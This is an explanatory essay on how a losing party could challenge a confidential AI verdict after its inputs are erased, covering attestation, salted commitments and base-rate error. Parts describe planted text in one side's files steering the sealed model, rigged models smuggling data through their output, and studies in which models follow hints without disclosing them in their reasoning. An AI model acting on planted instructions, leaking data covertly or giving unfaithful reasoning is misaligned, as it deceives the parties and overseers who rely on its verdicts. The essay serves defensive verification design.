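# Contesting the conclusions of a confidential AI whose inputs were destroyed

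## What is a sealed AI verdict, and why would its inputs be destroyed?

A sealed AI verdict is a short answer, often a single word such as "compliant" or "breach", that an AI model (the sealed model) gives after reading confidential records (its inputs) inside an isolated computing environment. The parties who supply the records agree beforehand on the model, the question and the permitted answers, and only the verdict leaves the environment. The operator then erases the records so that neither side learns what the other handed over. Nobody has publicly reported a real dispute decided by such a system. So far there are proposals, some working prototypes, and a good deal of older experience from courts and arms control with evidence that one side may not see.

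Suppose two AI developers, A and B, agree not to use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations to train any single model. Each suspects the other of cheating, but neither will show the records that could settle the matter, such as logs of which jobs ran on which chips, power bills, purchase orders, and the messages in which engineers explain what a run was for. B could learn from A's logs how A trains its models, which is most of what the two compete on. Checking compliance also takes judgment as well as arithmetic. If B trained a model for a month, changed the data, and then trained it for another month, somebody has to decide whether that was one run or two, and the best evidence may be a sentence in an engineer's chat.

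### Why a referee or a proof does not settle it

The old answer is a referee whom both sides trust. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, an essay on checking AI agreements between states and between firms, names the trouble with it. Human inspectors notice things beyond their task and recall them afterwards, whereas the parties can inspect a program down to the byte and build it so that it neither keeps nor transmits anything the job does not need. A referee who has studied A's logs cannot unlearn them, and may go to work for B next year. (She does have one virtue that a one-word verdict lacks: B can ask her for her reasons.)

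Fear of disclosure can stop a deal altogether. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyzes this problem for an inventor and a buyer. The buyer can use whatever the inventor reveals without paying for it, so the inventor reveals nothing and no sale takes place. Developers with training logs are in much the same position. Unless they can show the logs to a judge who cannot use them, A and B will probably either sign no limit or sign one that nobody checks.

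Cryptography can provide such a judge if the question is exact. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute an answer from their private data and learn nothing but the answer. The data are scrambled and processed by a circuit of simple logical steps. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes its targets as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per age group, and the circuit needs only an AND gate for each digit and a final sum.

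The question "One run or two?" has no such circuit. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) illustrates the gap with three parties who hold lists of prescribed drugs. One list has warfarin and aspirin, another has clopidogrel and naproxen, and the third has heparin and diclofenac. An exact comparison finds nothing in common. Someone who knows medicine sees shared drug classes, and the paper's expected answer is "Anticoagulants and NSAIDs". A pharmacologist might object that clopidogrel is an antiplatelet drug, not an anticoagulant, and competent people dispute the answers to other questions of this kind too.

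A language model is a very long calculation, so in principle the parties could run the entire model under encryption and have it read the engineers' messages. Computer scientists have built many such systems, but they are slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, reports that one system took about five minutes to generate each token (a word or piece of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems and finds that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it projects between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption.

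If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the fast end of that range comes to about 32 hours, not counting the time to prepare and transport some 1.4 terabytes of keys. A slower family of protocols takes 2.3 hours a token, so the same reasoning would take more than three months. Two governments with one dispute a year might accept a 32-hour wait. The threat model is probably a worse obstacle. Das and colleagues note that most of these systems assume the parties follow the protocol and only try to see data they shouldn't. A and B, however, are negotiating because each thinks the other cheats.

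Zero-knowledge proofs, by contrast, let a single prover convince others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Until recently, they took too much computation to be practical for large models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove that a model of 32 billion parameters had processed a sequence of 4,096 tokens exactly as claimed. Those proofs reveal some information about the computation, but FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, covers a model of 400.7 billion parameters and keeps its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret. However, Solberg had to replace the model with a version that computes in whole numbers, and on a standard text the two versions ranked the same next token highest at only 86.3% of positions.

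The difficulty for A and B is that a prover has to hold the data. Each can prove things about its own records, but a question that depends on both sets needs someone who is allowed to see both, which is the problem they started with. Such a proof also shows only that a given model gave a given answer to a given prompt, and the answer may still be wrong.

### The Trusted Capable Model Environment

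In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed using a machine learning model as a trusted third party, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. In the opening example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They prompt the model to answer "first" or "second", require the inputs to be 32-bit integers, and restrict the output to those two words.

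That is a toy example, since cryptographers solved the millionaires' problem in 1982. The paper's audit example is closer to a dispute. A regulator and a company agree on a model and a prompt for checking whether the company stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model gets access to the company's code and database, and can answer only YES or NO. For A and B, the prompt would state the compute limit and define a training run, and the permitted answers might be "no breach", "breach by A", "breach by B" and "breach by both". A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, however much data the model has read.

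The environment has to meet three requirements. Statelessness means that the model learns and retains nothing from the data it handles, so nothing can leak later and no party is harmed by what the model processed in an earlier session. Controlled information flow means that data move only along paths the parties fixed in advance, and that the parties can verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. Finally, the model must be trustworthy and capable, which means it is good enough at the task and behaves as the parties expect. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an open model built as a physical chip. The parties X-ray the chip to check it against the blueprints, put it in a Faraday cage, give it memory with an erasure routine in the hardware, and switch it off between uses. They acknowledge that present technology only partly meets the requirements.

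Theorems establish the correctness of multi-party computation, whereas their scheme depends on the model being good at its job. They doubt that anyone could ever fully prove the scheme sound, because a question in ordinary language does not map precisely onto a mathematical function. If B loses, nobody can prove to B that the verdict is right, but B also has no formula with which to show that it is wrong.

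The paper contains one small test of the model's accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 nodes, gave each a colouring in three colours, and asked Gemini-1.5-Flash whether the colouring was valid, meaning that no two connected nodes shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time. Its YES answers were usually correct (83% precision), but it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. These figures imply that close to three-quarters of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered YES would have been right about twice as often. If a valid colouring represents a compliant party, the model would have wrongly judged 86% of compliant parties to be non-compliant.

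The test is out of date. Gemini-1.5-Flash was a small, fast model from 2024, and Google has since released several generations of successors. The leading models of late 2026 can write and run the few lines of code needed to answer such a question exactly. Even in the original test, models wrote a correct checking program more often than they answered correctly without one. We can't use the 35% figure to estimate how often a current model would make mistakes on training logs. No published error rate exists for that task, and we couldn't infer one from a good score on graphs.

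A sealed model may also be less capable than the best models available. Parties who want to check everything that runs need open weights and open code, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, and that excludes most leading commercial systems. Duddu and He note that the 2025 proposal gave no concrete details for building it, and they have built a version on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. They used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters so that the model and its helper programs would fit on one chip, and they expect using larger models to be straightforward. On reading-comprehension questions about a private document, the three models scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match.

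The leakage results show why a verdict should be short. When an adversary crafted the questions, two of the three undefended models repeated protected details in every answer. Special training, plus a second model that screened the output, cut the rate to about 1%. The true rate could be higher, because this figure counts only details that an automatic detector had marked as sensitive. A four-way verdict prevents most of this leakage, but it also leaves B with very little text to dispute.

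### Commitments and attestation

Such a verdict is checkable mainly because of two tools. The simpler is the commitment, a short string that fixes a record without revealing it. Suppose B's record is the single line "Run 14: 2,048 chips, 31 days". B adds a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, such as 7c1e…a9. B gives A the string and keeps the line. If B later produces a copy with 2,047 chips, the function returns a completely different string, and A knows that this is not the record B committed to.

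Without the random number, A could hash every plausible combination of chips and days until one matched. A plain hash hides the contents of a long, irregular file but not those of a short, guessable one. Duddu and He describe an input commitment as a signature over a plain hash of the input, so their statement that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them is true only for long, irregular inputs. A commitment also doesn't show that the input is true, because it fixes a forged ledger as firmly as an honest one.

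Attestation concerns the program. A and B will hardly take an operator's word for which model is running, so the operator uses a processor with a closed-off region, known as a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and an AI developer, sets out the essentials. Not even the machine's own operating system can read the memory of that region, and debugging tools do not work inside it. The model has to compute on decrypted data, so the records do exist there in readable form for as long as it runs. To show outsiders what is in the region, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key. In the notation of Duddu and He, slightly simplified:

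attestation = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The nonce is a fresh random number chosen by whoever requests the certificate, which prevents anyone from passing off an old certificate as new. B has compiled the published source code itself, so it knows what the fingerprint should be. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, the agreed program is running on genuine hardware.

Duddu and He then chain the pieces together, so that one signature covers a whole run:

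proof of inference = Sign(Hash(prompt, input commitment, model fingerprint, output), nonce)

With this certificate, B can confirm that the agreed model, given the agreed prompt and the exact file B had committed to, answered "breach by B". In the prototype, the hardware took about a minute to fingerprint the model, after which signing and hashing added less than 0.2% to the running time. B cannot tell from the certificate whether A submitted an honest file or whether the model reasoned well.

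All of this depends on the hardware being secure. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial secrets, and reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He is not confident that the hardware would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

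### Why erase the inputs

Isolation protects the records while the model runs, and erasure protects them afterwards. A single store holding both rivals' training logs would be a very valuable target for a thief or a foreign intelligence service, and an easy one for a court order. Each side would have to trust the operator for as long as the copy existed. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses hardware that runs a program exactly once and then deletes its secrets, and treats this as a basis for "credible forgetting", the ability to show a rival something and have it gone afterwards. Proving that the deletion took place is a separate problem. But Shumailov and colleagues reported that in early 2025 Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism that guaranteed statelessness, so operators had to rely on outside isolation and on switching the machine off and on again.

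Without erasure, A and B might never hand over their logs, leaving no verdict to contest. But erasure also removes the record an appeal would rest on. The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommends that the owner of the data be able to check that the system does not save, copy or log it in any way that allows later access. That is good practice for a chat service, but it rules out the log an appeal tribunal would want.

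Shumailov and colleagues say little in their 2025 proposal about how to contest a verdict. They write that the participants' agreements with whoever hosts the model should cover "conflict resolution", alongside data handling and access controls, but they give no procedure for it. In their audit example, a YES leads to a notice to both the regulator and the company, but they don't say what the company can do if it thinks the model misread its code.

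The sealed model reads both sides' records and answers "breach by B", and the operator erases the inputs. B may still hold the originals of its own records, and if it made commitments, it can show that they match what it submitted. But B has never seen A's records, and it does not know whether the finding rests on its own logs, on something A supplied, or on a reading of the word "run" that nobody at B would have accepted.

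## What exactly can the losing party dispute, and how often would it be right?

B believes it kept to the compute limit. It could make six kinds of complaint about the verdict, and they need very different evidence.

| Complaint | What would settle it | Does that outlast erasure? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs were false, incomplete or tampered with | Originals and commitments for tampering; outside evidence, such as electricity use, for the rest | Yes, if the parties kept it |
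| A different program or model ran | Attestation | Yes |
| The model misread the inputs | Both sides' inputs and the model's reasoning | Only B's own originals |
| The question or rule was badly framed | The agreed prompt, and a trial of other wordings on the same inputs | The prompt does; the trial needs both sides' originals |
| A planted text to steer the model | A's files | Only if A keeps them |
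| The process leaked secrets | Signs outside the sealed environment | Yes, if there are any |

Attestation can settle the complaint that the wrong model was used, and the certificate can be kept because it is a short signed file with no secrets in it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing such certificates, covering the model, the audit code and the dataset, in a public registry. A certificate that covers only the model isn't enough, because the right model might give a different verdict with different decoding settings, which govern how it picks each word. The audit contract in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a peer-to-peer network that runs AI models, fixes these settings along with the model's weights, the runtime and the permitted hardware.

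Attestation has also failed in practice. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports several vulnerabilities in a Meta system that runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside sealed hardware. The vulnerabilities compromised users' privacy, and Meta has patched all of them. The firm concluded that any input the hardware does not measure can become a weakness. A valid certificate therefore answers B's complaint only for the components the hardware measures.

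B's commitment would expose tampering with B's own logs. B is more likely to suspect that A's records were false or had gaps. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that can catch some gaps. In it, a sealed model answers true, false, unsure or error to questions about a private codebase. The owner first hands over a list of hashes, one for each file. If the owner hides a listed file from a search and the model later requests that file, the model can detect the omission and stop. This check would miss a file that the owner left off the list from the start.

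*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another working prototype. A commenter objects to letting the parties submit data, since they could easily doctor it, and would rather have the sealed model query the data center directly. That would probably remove many complaints about inputs, but nobody would have a tidy copy of what the model read unless somebody arranged to keep one.

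Planted text is worse for B. Rowstron's example is a line in a file that tells the model to ignore errors. He thinks it is infeasible to keep such lines out, because the model has to read the raw files, so he relies on deterrence. Every file the model reads goes into a chain of hashes that both the owner and the sealed model sign, which leaves signed proof of any attempt to cheat. In his setting the owner wants a clean result for itself, whereas A might plant a line that makes B look guilty. The hashes would let B recognize the file if A handed it over, but A may hold the only copy. Shumailov and colleagues also warn that if the model is open, an attacker can work out in private which inputs will fool it.

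### The misread record and the badly worded rule

B can show from its originals that it changed the data between two months of training, but not that the model overlooked the change, because the model's reasoning is gone.

Rowstron has some evidence that a one-word answer can change when an irrelevant input does. His system answered five questions about each of 21 codebases that accompany published papers. He then ran it again with each codebase paired with a wrong paper, picked at random. Three of the questions concerned only the code (whether it was complete and tested, how polished it was, whether its cryptography was correct), so the wrong paper should have made no difference, but 18 of those answers changed. Rowstron puts this at less than 20% of the answers, which fits if one counts all 105, but it is 29% of the 63 answers to those three questions.

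A second model planned the questions from scratch each time, which may explain some of the changes, and Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand. He found that the changed answers were mostly borderline, and he advises people to read the detailed verdict and not rely on the final word, which is all B has.

The wording of the question, by contrast, is on record because both parties signed it, but they have to make it precise enough beforehand. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) discusses Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German regulator cleared the airline, partly because its prices were comparable to those of previous years. To make "comparable" checkable, the paper suggests a limit of 30% either side of the five-year average for the same fare tier, route and day. A and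 B could likewise agree that two jobs count as one run whenever the second starts from the weights the first produced. B could still argue that the rule is a bad one, despite having signed it.

Unlike the other complaints, a complaint about leaked secrets can be valid even if the party making it, A or B, is guilty. With four possible answers to each of 40 questions, the verdicts in Rowstron's prototype can leak at most 80 bits. The commenter on *Auditor in a box* describes how even one answer could be misused. A closed model that one side does not trust might check whether a company uses some training technique, and falsely report a breach if the company does. The finding would be overturned on appeal, but the rival would have learned that the company uses the technique. The hardware's timing or power use can also leak secrets, and Duddu and He's prototype is not designed to defend against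 this.

### Explanation, correction and a fresh decision

Most research on "contestability", the ability to challenge an automated decision, concerns individuals facing a government or a large company. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyzed 65 submissions to the Australian government on AI ethics and found no consensus on what contestability is, though many submitters wanted redress, meaning a new decision, compensation, or a reversal of the decision's effects. European data protection law gives a right to contest decisions made solely by automated processing, but only to individuals. A and B will probably have only the rights they write into their agreement, and they could include three.

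A right to an explanation would give B the reasons for the verdict. Lyons, Miller and Velloso point out in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2020) that a challenger needs some information to decide whether to contest, and on what grounds. Erasure removes the right to an explanation unless somebody has kept the model's reasoning. A model could write a new explanation afterwards, but without the inputs that explanation would be a guess.

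A right to have an error corrected is separate from a right to an explanation. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a challenge concerns whether the decision followed the rules. Their procedure for checking this needs a record of the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time, and the program version. Where privacy prevents such records, they suggest recomputing the decision under observation, which would reveal only some violations. Erasure removes B's right to correction if the error lies in A's records or in the model's reasoning, but B can still have an error corrected if the wrong model ran or if someone altered B's file.

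A right to a fresh decision is least affected by the destruction of the inputs, because B doesn't have to find the error. Somebody has to judge the question again, and both sides' originals would be enough for that. But A has won and has no reason to resubmit its logs, so A can block the fresh decision unless the agreement obliges it to keep the logs and hand them over.

A fresh decision has drawbacks even when A cooperates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes an appeal process for audits of research contributions. A review board may order a new audit by a separate team, but the proposal strongly encourages it to rely mainly on the original audit meeting, because a second meeting gives the audited team more time to prepare. Erasure leaves A and B with only a fresh decision, the option this proposal discourages. The audit's restrictions also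 stay in force during the appeal, so under a similar rule an innocent B would remain restricted until the appeal ended.

*Auditor in a box* is much more optimistic. It argues that if a finding of breach is false, exonerating evidence exists somewhere, and the accused party has every incentive to produce it. It claims that this can resolve "basically any dispute". That seems plausible when a company's own records triggered the alarm and the company can explain them. It is less plausible for B, because the exonerating evidence may be in A's files, or B may have to prove that a secret training run never took place.

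B can also challenge the system as a whole. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in the US public defense community about forensic software such as facial recognition. They distinguish between contesting a single output, a decision based on it, and the entire system. To contest the entire system, B needs a copy of the model and test cases that resemble real training logs, but not the erased records. Several interviewees complained that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge allowed defenders to examine the tool rigorously. Withdrawing it may help the current defendant, but it leaves the software untested for later cases.

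### How many breach verdicts would be wrong?

Testing the system gives B an error rate, which is easy to misread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model makes 1,000 checks and the party really is in breach in 2% of them. The model catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant parties. It therefore catches 19 of the 20 breaches and wrongly flags 9.8 of the 980 compliant parties. Of its 28.8 breach verdicts, 34% are false, although it is right about 99% of the compliant parties.

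Mixing up those two percentages is called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate here is how common breaches are. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) has an extreme example, in which 10 of a million radio signals come from extraterrestrials and an algorithm misclassifies one natural signal in a thousand. The algorithm would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect at most 10 extraterrestrial signals.

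In the notation of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), π is the base rate and q is the false positive rate, here the share of compliant parties that the model flags. If s is the share of breaches it catches, then Bayes' rule gives:

share of breach verdicts that are wrong = q(1 − π) / [q(1 − π) + sπ]

With q at 1% and s at 95%, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

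| Real breaches per 1,000 checks | True findings | False findings | Share of breach verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.95 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |

Nuclear arms control gives some indication of which row is realistic. Serious cheating there appears to be rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest verification systems, which detected all of them. But the number of checks can be large. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If each had ended in a verdict from the invented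 model, and every state had complied, there would have been about 30 false findings of breach.

With 2% real breaches, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave only 5% of breach verdicts wrong. Experience with software that detects computer intrusions suggests that a rate that low is hard to reach. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) puts most machine-learning detectors at around one false alarm per hundred harmless events, and the rare exception at one per thousand. Those detectors are older and do a different job, so they are only a rough guide to how a current language model would perform when reading logs.

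All this assumes routine checks. If A demands a check because it has seen something suspicious enough to make a breach as likely as not, only about 1% of breach verdicts are wrong. The same model's breach verdicts can therefore differ greatly in reliability, so a tribunal should want to know why the check took place.

The calculation also assumes that errors are random, which they may not be. If the agreed definition of a run wrongly catches every developer that pauses training to change its data, B will lose every time it pauses for that reason. If A has planted text, the 1% measured on honest records no longer applies.

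B usually knows whether it complied. The 34% is an estimate for outsiders, who also have to account for appeals by guilty parties. If all the flagged parties in the 2% example contested their verdicts by claiming to have complied, about one in three would be right. A working appeal would clear some of the innocent, and a second model might catch some of the errors. *Auditor in a box* concludes from its own appeals process that designers can use a more sensitive model, which misses fewer breaches but raises more false alarms. Suppose that model caught 99% of breaches but flagged 5% of compliant parties. With 2% real breaches, 71% of its breach verdicts would be wrong, and the innocent parties would depend on an appeal that works without the inputs.

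### When the wrong verdict is "compliant"

The opposite mistake, a missed breach, harms A. In the 2% example, the model misses one breach and declares about 971 parties compliant, so roughly one "compliant" verdict in a thousand is wrong.

That is too optimistic, because the 95% detection rate can cover only breaches that leave a trace in the inputs. The IAEA's older safeguards focused on declared facilities, and Baker reports that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Suppose that half of the 20 breaches took place in unrecorded data centers. The model would then miss 10.5 breaches, and about 1% of its "compliant" verdicts would be wrong. The share of its breach verdicts that are false would also rise, from 34% to 51%, because it would catch fewer real breaches but flag just as many innocent parties.

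A is in a weaker position to object than B was. It can check the attestation, the prompt and its own inputs, but it never had B's logs, and B has no reason to keep them after getting the verdict it wanted. A's best hope is evidence from elsewhere. The IAEA receives tips from national intelligence agencies, and A might similarly learn of an unexplained data center through spies or satellites and demand a new check.

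If the model were allowed a third answer, such as the "unsure" in Rowstron's prototype, it would not have to label doubtful cases "breach" or "compliant". The parties would still have to agree on the consequences of that answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* applies the same restrictions to "unable to assess" as to a failure until the audit meeting takes place. If "unsure" required B to stop training, B would want to contest that verdict too.

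## What has to survive the destruction for a challenge to be possible?

B can contest a verdict only with material that somebody kept, and the parties have to agree before the sealed model runs on what to keep. The table lists what each item adds, from the bare verdict to full copies of the records.

| What the parties keep | What B can newly test | What it costs in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Only the wording of the rule, because both sides have the signed prompt | At most two bits for a four-way answer |
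| The model's reasons | Whether the model got a fact wrong that B can look up | Anything the reasons mention |
| Attestation | Whether the agreed model and program ran | Almost nothing |
| Commitments to the inputs | Whether a file that turns up later is the file the model read | Nothing with a random salt; short records may leak without one |
| Each party's originals | Whether a fresh judgment of the same records agrees | Nothing new until an appeal, but the records go on existing |

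The items that are more useful to B don't necessarily reveal more secrets. The model's reasons are the most likely to leak confidential information, and they are less useful than they look. The originals are the most useful to B, and A never needs to see B's copies.

### The verdict and its reasons

If the parties keep only the verdict, B can't show that it came from this run, since anyone could have typed the word "breach". B can still argue about the rule, test a copy of the model on invented cases or look for outside evidence.

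Releasing the model's explanation along with its verdict could make the verdict easier to challenge, but it could also leak much more confidential information. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a design for monitoring data centers, uses a ceiling of about 17 bits per token for a model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 151,936. At that ceiling, a paragraph of 150 tokens could carry about 2,550 bits. Rowstron points out that his limit of 80 bits per session is too low to leak a 256-bit encryption key, but about fifteen tokens of text could carry one at 17 bits per token.

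That is the capacity available to someone who has rigged the model to smuggle data out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that checking the text later with an exact replay reduces the hidden capacity to around 0.1 bits per token, or 15 bits for the whole paragraph. But a replay doesn't limit what an honest model openly writes. Suppose the explanation reads, "The second job started from the first job's weights, after B replaced a third of its code data with synthetic problems." A would probably pay a lot for that sentence, even though it carries far fewer bits than the ceiling allows.

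The parties could instead draw up a list of reasons beforehand and have the model pick one. With 32 reasons on the list, the choice adds five bits to the verdict. B would learn, say, that the model relied on shared starting weights rather than the short gap between the two jobs. But the list would have no entry for a mistake nobody foresaw.

Rowstron's prototype encrypts the transcript and the model's reasons so that only the audited party, and not the party asking the questions, can read them. The audited party can produce them later, for example in court. This works because every record in the audit belongs to the audited party. But in the dispute between A and B, an explanation written for B may quote A's logs. The model could write a separate explanation for each side using only that side's records, but B's explanation might then cover only part of the verdict.

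The explanation may also fail to describe what drove the answer. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested this by nudging a model towards an answer, for example with a hint in the question, and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the nudge. Models have often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, and tests in 2025 found the same in newer models that reason at length before they answer. Other experiments have found that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps, those steps tend to be a better guide to what it did. The question "One run or two?" may not be that hard, because a model could settle on an answer at first reading and then write a justification.

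Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives examples of rules that rival states might adopt. The first is that developers should keep their models' written reasoning monitorable, meaning that the model needs the reasoning to do the task and that the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. Such a rule suggests that developers can't take monitorability for granted.

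B can therefore use the model's stated reasons to attack a verdict, but A can't use them to defend one with much confidence. If the model writes that the second job used the first job's weights, and B's logs show that the second job started from scratch, B has found an error, whether or not that claim led to the verdict. If B finds no error, it has learned little, because a planted line in A's files could have changed the verdict without appearing in the explanation.

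### Attestation on hardware that somebody can break

Attestation reveals almost nothing confidential and establishes which model ran, provided the hardware is secure. In 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the isolation of current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases the teams obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a run that never happened.

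How strongly a valid certificate counts against B depends on who has been alone with the machine. If the server stood in A's building, the certificate is weak evidence, because A had both the access and the motive to tamper with the server. Tampering is harder if the server is in a neutral building with guards from both sides. The parties should then keep the entry records and camera footage along with the certificate, because its credibility depends on them.

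Attackers can exploit software flaws without entering the building. Some of the weaknesses Trail of Bits found in the WhatsApp system were of this kind, and Meta could patch them. But a patch doesn't repair certificates the hardware signed earlier. In *Attestable Audits*, the hardware's signature covers its firmware and the loaded system image, so users can stop accepting a version once someone finds a flaw in it. The paper cites published attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025.

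This gives the losing party a reason to keep the full certificate, not just a note that it was valid. Suppose B loses in January, and in November a university publishes a serious flaw in the firmware version listed on B's certificate. B now has a new but limited argument, because the flaw shows only that tampering was possible. The agreement needs a rule for when a new flaw reopens verdicts from the affected machines. Verdicts won't stay settled for long if every flaw reopens them, but if none ever does, a party that knows of a flaw has a strong incentive to exploit it and keep quiet.

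The graphics chip is another weak point. Shumailov and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200, unlike ordinary processors, had no mechanism for keeping data in the chip's memory confidential. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports a 2025 attack on another Nvidia card, in which changing a single bit of a model's weights could sharply reduce its accuracy. A fingerprint taken when the model loads would not reveal a change made later, so B needs evidence about the machine's condition during the run as well as at the start. The Toronto work concerned cards that several cloud customers share, however, and a sealed model should have its machine to itself, so the result doesn't show that anyone could corrupt a verdict this way.

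One response, suggested in *Attestable Audits*, is to run the same check on several makers' hardware. Each party can decide afterwards which maker's certificate it believes. The extra certificates make the verdict harder to forge, but the records now sit in several environments, and breaking any one of them leaks the records.

Cankaya would rather not depend on any shared chip. He thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or their own. He also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side brings a computer it trusts, a third party supplies another, and all of them process the same data in a sealed room that nothing leaves unless their answers match.

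That arrangement protects B if A rigs its machine, because B's own machine would give a different answer. But a machine rigged to give a wrong answer also blocks the release, which can signal one bit to its owner. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many such failures they will tolerate before they suspect foul play.

### Commitments, and the originals that match them

Cryptographers call the random number in a commitment a salt:

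commitment = Hash(salt, record)

If B hashes the record from the first section, "Run 14: 2,048 chips, 31 days", without a salt, A can recover it by guessing. A knows the format because the agreement prescribes it. If the run could have used 1 to 100,000 chips for 1 to 365 days, there are 36.5 million possible lines. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in under four seconds and find the line whose hash matches B's.

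Now B adds a random 128-bit salt. For each of the 36.5 million lines, A has to consider about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a motivated attacker could compute 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of a specialized Bitcoin-mining chip. At that rate, trying every salt for just one line would take around 50 quadrillion years.

To open the commitment, B hands over the record and the salt, and the tribunal repeats the calculation. B must look after the salt as carefully as the record, because the record can't be checked against the commitment without it. B should also use a new salt for each record. If B used the same salt for every record and revealed it to open one, A could go back to guessing the rest.

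Short messages are as easy to guess as short ledger lines. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data center that sends out a model's answers in small pieces, each with its own hash. If a piece holds one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a rival needs only a lookup table with 200,000 entries to recover it. In a month, a single mining chip could guess any sequence of up to about four tokens, or up to about seven if the text makes sense, because only a thousand or so tokens are likely to follow any given one. An engineer's message that reads "yes, same run" would fall well within that range. They propose hashing stretches of at least ten tokens. Unpredictable details in the data, such as exact timestamps, also make guessing harder, as a salt does.

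If B makes one commitment for a whole year of messages, it has to open the entire year in an appeal to prove what one message said. A separate salted commitment for each message lets B open only the one in question, but B then has to keep a salt for every message.

Commitments let an appeal tribunal use the original files as evidence, because it can confirm that both sides have submitted the same files the sealed model read. The tribunal can then put the question to a new judge. B, without reading A's files, can also ask the tribunal to search them for planted text. If there were no commitments, B could submit an edited copy of its logs, and A would be right to object.

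A match proves only that the files are the same, not that they were true or complete. A commitment made on the day of the check covers only what the party chose to submit that day, and the party may have had months to edit it.

Each party must also still have its originals when the appeal comes. If A won, it would be better off if its copies disappeared. The agreement can fix a period for which both sides must keep their originals and salts, and can count a missing file against whoever lost it. Under a strict version of this rule in Cankaya's design, a party that can't produce the data behind one of its commitments fails the check. The rule removes the incentive to discard files, but an honest party can lose its case because a disk broke, so each party will want several copies.

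### Capturing first and challenging later

The main weakness of commitments that the parties make themselves is the gap between keeping a log and committing to it. Cankaya and colleagues close part of that gap by having the other side make the commitments continuously while the data center is running. Cankaya summarizes the approach as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

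Suppose A wants to monitor a data center that belongs to B. A splitter, which is two strands of glass fiber fused together, copies the traffic that crosses the boundary of the building. A simple device called a network tap reads the copy and hashes it in batches, and it may send only the hashes to A. B receives a copy of the tap's output through a second splitter and recalculates the hashes from its own data, so it would notice if the tap tried to send anything else. B's equipment also evens out the timing of the signal, since the gaps between hashes could otherwise carry a message.

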